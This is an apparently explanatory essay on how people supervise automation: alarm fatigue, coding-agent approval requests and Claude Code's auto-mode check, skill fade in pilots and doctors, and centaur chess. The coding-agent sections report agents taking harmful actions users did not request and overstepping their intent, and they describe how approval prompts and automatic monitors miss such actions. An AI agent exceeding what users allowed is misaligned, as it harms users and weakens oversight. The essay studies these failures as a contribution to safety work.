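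Self-reports are a poor substitute for that measurement. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science and engineering students and found that those who trusted and routinely used generative AI reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework. A survey like this can't show whether AI use weakened these habits or appealed to students who already lacked them. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, multiple-choice survey items failed to detect surrender. It appeared only in students' own descriptions of how they had stopped judging what the AI was doing.

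Some of those students had found ways to make that judgement themselves again. They had the AI work in small steps that they could test, edited its plan before it wrote any code, and started a new chat when it went off track. A short piece of code with a test takes much less effort to check than a finished program.

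## Alarms and approval requests that people stop reading

An AI that works in small steps is easier to check, but each step takes up someone's attention. When alarms or approval requests interrupt people often and are seldom worth reading, people learn to dismiss them, including the ones that matter. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

The habit of clicking whatever lets them carry on working may lead people to under-rely or over-rely on a machine. It may lead a doctor to dismiss a correct warning, or a programmer to approve an AI's harmful command without reading it.

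### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital's ordering system screens 100,000 prescriptions and issues alerts for 95% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common dangerous prescriptions are.

| Dangerous prescriptions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
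| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and 2% of alerts flag a dangerous one. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread is then right 98% of the time and saves a little time on each. The doctor learns little from the mistakes, because a dangerous combination of drugs harms only some patients, often after they have gone home.

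Making the system more sensitive would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. Even if it caught every dangerous prescription in the bottom row, about 98% of its alerts would still be false. Cutting false alerts from 5% to 0.5% of safe prescriptions would raise the share of correct alerts from 2% to 16%.

Some real systems are not much better than the bottom row. In an emergency department study described by Pharmaceutical Press, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and most of those overrides were justified.

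### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Doctors override a drug alert when they dismiss it and prescribe the drug anyway. In the 23 observational studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% for warnings that two drugs may interact.

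Doctors may override an alert even when it is labelled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's system classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two types of blood thinner accounted for half of the alerts.

These doctors may have been right to override the alerts. When the hospital's pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. But across the studies in the 2020 review, experts judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides in primary care and found 68.2% appropriate. Some of the inappropriate ones exposed patients to sharp falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The sample came from the 62 prescribers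 who overrode alerts most often, so the average prescriber may have done better.

An override rate is therefore a poor measure of alert fatigue. The share of correct alerts that doctors override, which is their under-reliance rate, is more useful. If only 2% of alerts are correct, doctors who override 80% of all alerts could be following every correct one or none. The reasons doctors enter do not resolve this, since a common one, "will monitor", does not show whether they read the alert. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed looked at what happened to patients.

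### Too many warnings, or the same one too often

People might stop responding to warnings because they have too many to sort through (overload), or because their response weakens after seeing the same one too many times (habituation). Removing useless alerts would help with overload, while changing an alert's appearance might help with habituation.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined alert fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, including more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders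 that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

The researchers then followed six newly introduced reminders and found that acceptance of them did not decline over time. This counts against simple habituation, though they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their main results compare different clinicians, so they cannot prove that extra reminders lowered acceptance. The researchers could learn little from drug alerts, because clinicians already accepted fewer than 1% of them.

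In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation more directly by showing computer warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. With each repetition, people's eyes paused on fewer points of the warning and visual areas of the brain responded less. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week.

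In a second experiment, 102 students spent three weeks installing and ranking phone apps, three each weekday, from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and they had to pass a quiz on those permissions. At first they rejected 87% of these apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

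More than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission and were worth reading, so the base rate does not explain this decline. Much of it was probably due to inattention, because giving the warnings a new colour or animation removed about two-thirds of the decline. Students may have concluded that the apps were safe, since installing them did no visible harm, but a change in the warnings' appearance would not have altered that conclusion. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to warnings that keep changing.

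### AI agents that ask permission

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Some commands can delete data or publish a password, so many agents ask the user for approval before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

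Like a high override rate, a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a routine command gives them little to disagree with.

A better test of whether people read approval requests is to plant a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews commands before they run, blocked 89% of the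 same commands.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The drop could be habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so repetition within the session cannot be the main reason for the misses.

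Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers had less reason to be careful than programmers whose own files are at risk. Still, the gap is very large. The testers rejected only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Programmers' reports about themselves are more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

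Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

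### Approving a command without understanding it

Even someone who reads every request may not know what they are approving. A typical request shows a one-line command whose effects may depend on files the user has not seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The study examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give enough information for an informed decision.

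With an uninformative request, even a careful reading of the command would have had almost no chance of finding the error. The user would have had to open the script, which might have taken longer than writing the command by hand.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care with its commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code is not enough, because a command can leak a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines changed, were more careful about several sensitive kinds of action.

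Permission can also extend much further than the user intended. Half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Many of these rules covered every Python script, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Anthropic also examined dangerous actions that its automatic check had let through. The check had usually detected the danger but had wrongly treated an earlier remark or approval as consent.

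### Replacing requests with an automatic check

Anthropic said it replaced many of these requests because of approval fatigue. In its auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, partly because programmers can review and undo such edits later. Most other actions go to the automatic check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

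The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. That rate is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine missed cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

False alarms do less damage in this system because the agent usually deals with them. After a refusal, it looks for a safer method, and a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A designer can therefore make the check fairly cautious without interrupting people too often.

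In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

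### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users may supervise an agent well without approving each step. They might let it run, watch what it does and stop it when it goes wrong. According to Blockchain News, data Anthropic published in February 2026 showed that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

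The change in approvals may partly reflect preferences about settings. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that Claude Code originally asked about every action by default, so new users may not yet have changed that setting. Interruptions nearly doubled, but The Decoder concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". If experienced users set longer tasks, each turn contains more actions, and they may interrupt no more often per action than beginners. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

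Watching does seem to catch some kinds of error. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A watcher has time to notice a misguided approach, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts.

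The watcher is also doing a task that people did badly in the monitoring experiments, and the periods of watching are getting longer. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of the same Anthropic data, reports that in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

### Fewer requests, riskier requests or finished work

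The simplest way to reduce approval requests is a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer in which the agent can act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. A sandbox protects even people who pay no attention, but only if someone has set it up correctly. It also gets in the way of work that needs the internet or other systems.

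Users could also write rules in advance about what to allow. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. User-written rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received approval requests, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

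Ranking requests by risk reduces the number people have to review and also raises the proportion that are dangerous. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and an automatic check flags 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's two tests. Out of 100,000 commands, it would flag about 489, of which 89 would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only those would find danger in 18% of requests instead of 0.1%, and so would have much more reason to read them. However, 11 dangerous commands would run without review. Reviewing every command could in principle catch those, but people who rejected dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did would let through about 86 of the 100 dangerous commands.

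Another option is to approve the agent's plan beforehand and review the finished work. There are few plans to approve, and some designs make users answer questions about the plan before the agent starts. Reviewing finished code works well for mistakes that can be undone, but agents now produce so much code that people struggle to keep up. Anthropic estimates that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. It also says that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more changes for inclusion in shared code. If total review time stays the same, reviewers have about 20% less time for each change.

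In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce. About half said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao in which changes co-written by AI got fewer comments and reviews than those written by humans alone, and developers merged them faster. Reviewers may have been careless, or the changes may have been simpler.

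Automated tests can take over some of this work, though only 38% of the developers relied on them to review agents' code. The tests also show little about what an agent did while writing the code, such as which files it read or where it sent data. Finding that out afterwards requires a record, and only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

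## How skills fade when the machine does the work

A programmer can review an agent's code only if they understand it well enough to spot its faults, and relying on the agent may gradually weaken that understanding. People can lose a skill they no longer practise. Beginners may never acquire it, because the machine does the work they would have learned from. Even people who have the skill may not know what is going on when they need to use it, which human-factors researchers call being out of the loop.

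People are worse at checking a machine when their skills have faded, when they never learned those skills, or when they have lost track of what is happening. A pilot whose skills have faded may sense that something is wrong but take too long to work out what, or fly badly after taking over. A pilot who never learned the skill does not know what the right answer would look like, and a refresher course cannot restore a skill the pilot never had. A skilled pilot who has only lost track of the flight needs only information, but may have just seconds to gather it.

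### What airline pilots forget

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become much worse at the thinking that instrument flying requires, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position.

Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot which way to steer) switched off. They could still fly this way, straying from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes while descending, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot,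 a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble holding their speed when they broke off a landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

The pilots did much worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all still remembered how to tune the radio beacons and fly to them, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misidentified the point for breaking off the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards.

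The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have announced them. When the pilot's altimeter went wrong, all 16 remarked on it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. The pilots were good at noticing faults but much worse at diagnosing them, which is the part of the job that automation leaves to them.

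During the flights, an experimenter regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills by following along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they think about something else. That is plausible, but pilots who daydreamed in the simulator may have done badly because they were inattentive that day, not because they had been inattentive for years. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could show that the pilots were weak at navigation but not how good they had once been.

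### Air France 447

A similar airspeed fault had led to the loss of an airliner five years earlier. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330, Air France flight 447, was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the crew never understood that they were in one. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft was falling at nearly 11,000 feet a minute when the recording ended, and all 228 people on board died.

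According to DW, Air France had argued that the stall alarm malfunctioned and that the copilots were not to blame. French investigators found that the alarm had sounded only when it should. However, it was designed to fall silent whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so silence did not mean the stall was over. The investigators also found that the flight director may have led the crew to believe they were doing the right thing.

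The official findings only loosely support the common view of the crash as a case of skills eroded by automation. The copilots' records showed no training in recognising or recovering from a stall at high altitude, or in flying by hand there, so they could not have lost these skills. Automation probably helped to hide the gap in their training, since the autopilot normally flies the aircraft during cruise. The two copilots were not unusual, because other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed.

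Being out of the loop mattered at least as much. The failure took the copilots completely by surprise, and they could not make sense of it in the minute after the autopilot disconnected. The investigators described it as a "simple" loss of airspeed information, and the engines worked normally throughout. A crew that had been flying by hand would have known the normal pitch and thrust, and might have held them.

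### The colonoscopy study

Lost skill is easier to measure in doctors who use AI on some days and not on others. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate at four Polish clinics before and after they introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. After its introduction, whether the system was on depended on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

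In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI system arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Something other than AI could still have caused the drop, because the study had no comparison clinics that went without AI during the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each inspection took.

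Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, slightly fewer than without it a few months earlier. The data fit two explanations. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops, as expected if those rates were partly luck, but luck does not explain well why rates fell at all four clinics.

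Some readers drew firmer conclusions than the researchers did. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, wrote that it showed doctors' skills were already shifting. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that researchers in the field still had to establish whether the effect was real. Romańczyk also said, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently. The team did not find out whether the drop reversed.

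If the effect is real, it also makes the trials in which AI increased detection harder to interpret. Doctors in the unaided group often use AI on other days, so they may be doing worse than if they had never used it. In the Polish clinics, a comparison limited to the later months would make AI appear to raise detection by 2.9 points.

Two later studies found no loss of skill. In one, Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doctors at one centre were followed for three years, and their adenoma detection without AI did not decline. But three years of practice could have hidden a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

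In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the table's figures are better compared within a row than between rows.

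| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Most of that gain seems to remain in the last column, but mainly because the doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in that phase. The lasting gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, so there was no clear sign that these doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill by using it.

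The two results may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would look more like a change in attention than a lost skill. The growths missed in Poland may also have been mostly small, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the Norwegian count left out the smallest polyps. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to allow for a drop of about 5 points.

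### Learning from answers and from hints

Unlike experienced doctors, who had already built their skills before using AI, students who use it from the start may never build theirs. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* drew on ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and attributed students' poorer retention to cognitive surrender. The researchers could not see who used AI, so they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with a graph on the screen.

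In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and did not detectably change among ten-year-olds. Students did not speed up on word problems in supervised placement tests, which suggests they had not simply become better at them.

On supervised questions that tested retention, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would have had about a 64% chance. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, so a teacher who saw only those results would have thought students were improving. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* took its study times and retention results from separate sets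 of records, so it cannot show that the students who worked faster were the ones who retained less.

Experiments support the same explanation. In a study of about 1,000 students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The access raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%.

Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* names the researchers as Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin and says the engineers were learning a new software library. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, and the others 67%. The AI group had particular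 trouble with questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which they would need to do to check an AI's code. The quiz shows that they learned less about one unfamiliar library, but it doesn't show that they had become worse programmers.

Learners do more of the work themselves when a tool gives them a hint instead of the answer. A language model can give either, depending on its instructions and what the learner asks for. In the Anthropic experiment, engineers who had the AI generate code and simply took it did badly on the quiz, while those who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations did better. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. An explanation can also give away the whole answer, so this is only indirect evidence for hints.

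Even an expert programmer may not understand a particular program if an AI wrote it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students who built software quickly but by the eighth week could not make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Storey calls this gradual loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. It is a slower way of being out of the loop. General programming practice would not cure it, because the team lacked knowledge of its own system. One student team cannot show how common the problem is, and programmers also lost track of large systems before AI.

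### Which skills can safely go

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Yet people have given up many skills without regret. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that many doctors would struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs the way eighteenth-century doctors did, without a stethoscope.

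Surgery offers a more recent example. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Within 15 to 20 years, the technology had improved so much that surgeons could deal with many complications without opening the abdomen, which made the old skill less necessary. However, some patients may have needed it in the meantime.

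Van de Sande and colleagues make the strongest case for letting some skills decline. If an AI reliably spots growths, doctors can put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They might get worse at finding growths unaided while their patients do better. This is possible, but the Polish figures show no sign of it, since detection with AI was no higher than before. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves say that this shift in effort becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

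The stethoscope is a poor comparison for AI because it only carries sounds, which the doctor still has to interpret. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist also quoted by Rosenbluth, argues that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. A system's performance can get worse as the world changes after its training, and someone has to notice. In colonoscopy the need is more immediate. If the AI leaves a growth unmarked, the only safeguard is the doctor's own search, so the doctor needs that skill even when the system is working normally.

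When a person only has to take over if the machine stops, much depends on how quickly they must do it. Qazinform mentions accountants who forgot how to do some routine tasks after using automated software for more than a decade. If the software failed, they could probably look up the procedure or ask a colleague who remembered it, so a firm may need only a few people who keep the skill. The crew of flight 447 had no time to do either. Someone who must take over within seconds needs to have the skill already and to know what the machine was doing just before it stopped.

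The part of a skill that people practise also matters. The pilots in Casner's study had kept most of their skill at controlling the plane by hand despite little practice, but they were poor at tracking their position and diagnosing faults. More hours of hand-flying with the map and warning systems on would mainly exercise the manual control they had kept.

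## Centaur chess: what the human added, and for how long

Pilots keep up their skills partly so they can take over when the automation fails. In chess, the question is whether a person can still improve on a program that plays better than they do. Players have tested this since 1998 by using computers during their games, so chess has the longest record of human-machine teams, which players call centaurs.

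### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in what he called advanced chess. Each player had a PC running a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and recommends moves. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the engine protected both players from tactical blunders, so they could concentrate on strategy. The match ended 3–3, although a month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He concluded that the engine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

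The match had only six games and no engine played alone, so it could not show whether either team was better than its machine. Eight "freestyle" tournaments on the website Playchess between 2005 and 2008 made that comparison possible. Entrants could use any computers and any human help, or let an engine play by itself.

Two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra entered the first tournament, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. When four teams were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

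ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winning team as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They had three ordinary computers and four chess engines. Some grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without a computer, a player rated that far below an opponent should score about 3 points in 1,000 games. In the final, ZackS beat a grandmaster and his even stronger colleague 2.5 to 1.5.

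Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The final by itself is weak evidence that ZackS was the better team. If the teams had been equally good and drawn half their games, ZackS would have scored at least 2.5 out of 4 about 36% of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole run, because ZackS had also won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, each time finishing a full point ahead of everyone else.

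It is less certain that the winners' process made the difference, because Kasparov inferred this from the result and nobody measured how the teams worked. Some spectators suspected that a top grandmaster was secretly helping the winning team, ZackS. The rules would have allowed that, but it would have undermined Kasparov's conclusion, since the human would no longer have been weak. ChessBase reported that the team had no titled players. ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* reports that ZackS missed the final of the second tournament. ChessBase also noted that none of the earlier champions reached the final of the eighth, so whatever the winners did better did not reliably keep them ahead.

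### What the human did

*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) lists several ways a person could improve an engine's play. Much of the work came before the game, when players chose openings and analysed the critical lines in depth. During the game, they decided how to spend their time, which moves to examine longer, and whether the engine should analyse one line or several. They also compared engines with different strengths and chose between moves that the engines rated equal.

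The winner of the fifth tournament, in 2007, was a Danish mathematician rated 2163, well below grandmaster level. He ran the same engine on two computers, one searching for the single best line and the other comparing up to four. One of his games seemed headed for a draw, but he knew engines often misjudged endings with only kings and pawns when these were still many moves away. He searched those endings and found a winning line, which his opponent allowed. Lee and See would say his trust had high specificity, because he relied on the engine for tactics but not for distant pawn endings.

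Engines missed such chances because they searched only a limited number of moves ahead. A person could plan further ahead and have the engine check each step for blunders.

People also made things worse by losing time operating the programs, making input mistakes, and sometimes interrupting an analysis that would have found the best move. In one 2014 game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen move, but several engines rated it as no better than a draw, and he traded pieces into a level ending instead. Nickel thought Günes had trusted the engines too much. This was a commission error, though an understandable one, since one popular engine took 80 minutes to suggest the winning move in tests Nickel reported.

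### Centaurs against engines alone

Entrants in freestyle tournaments differed in hardware and preparation, so the results do not show whether centaurs were better than engines. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to analyse games from all eight freestyle tournaments and games that engines had played alone in the same years. Each group had about 850 performances of at least 100 moves.

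Regan first ranked the performances by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move. Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. He then ranked them by average error, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the chosen moves than its own. By this measure, freestyle entrants took slightly under half of the top places. Adjusting the errors for how one-sided each position was did not change that.

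A player can agree with Stockfish more often than a rival does and still have a higher average error. Suppose a centaur agrees with Stockfish on 70 moves in 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 30, while an engine agrees on only 60 and loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the other 40. The centaur's average error is 0.03 of a pawn per move, and the engine's is 0.02.

Neither figure measures playing strength directly. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had, so it might have underrated a good plan that was too long for it to search. The freestyle group also included some engines that entered without human help. The engines with the best average error came from test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. Regan's results are compatible with a modest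 advantage for centaurs, but they do not establish one.

A 2014 tournament came closer to a direct test. Its 30 entrants all played each other, and in every round they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur won | Draw | Engine won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
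| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| A private engine on powerful hardware | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 |

The centaurs led by 53.5 points to 42.5, but they played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played White and Black equally often, they would have scored about 54%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They only broke even against the private engine, so better hardware may have made up for the missing human.

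Most of the centaurs' advantage seems to have come from preparation. They had White in 20 of their 24 wins, and Nickel concluded that they mainly exploited good openings. A centaur team called Intagrand won the event with 20.5 points out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) describes one of its four members as a leading compiler of opening books and databases. But Alcala, the runner-up, worked alone and finished only a point behind.

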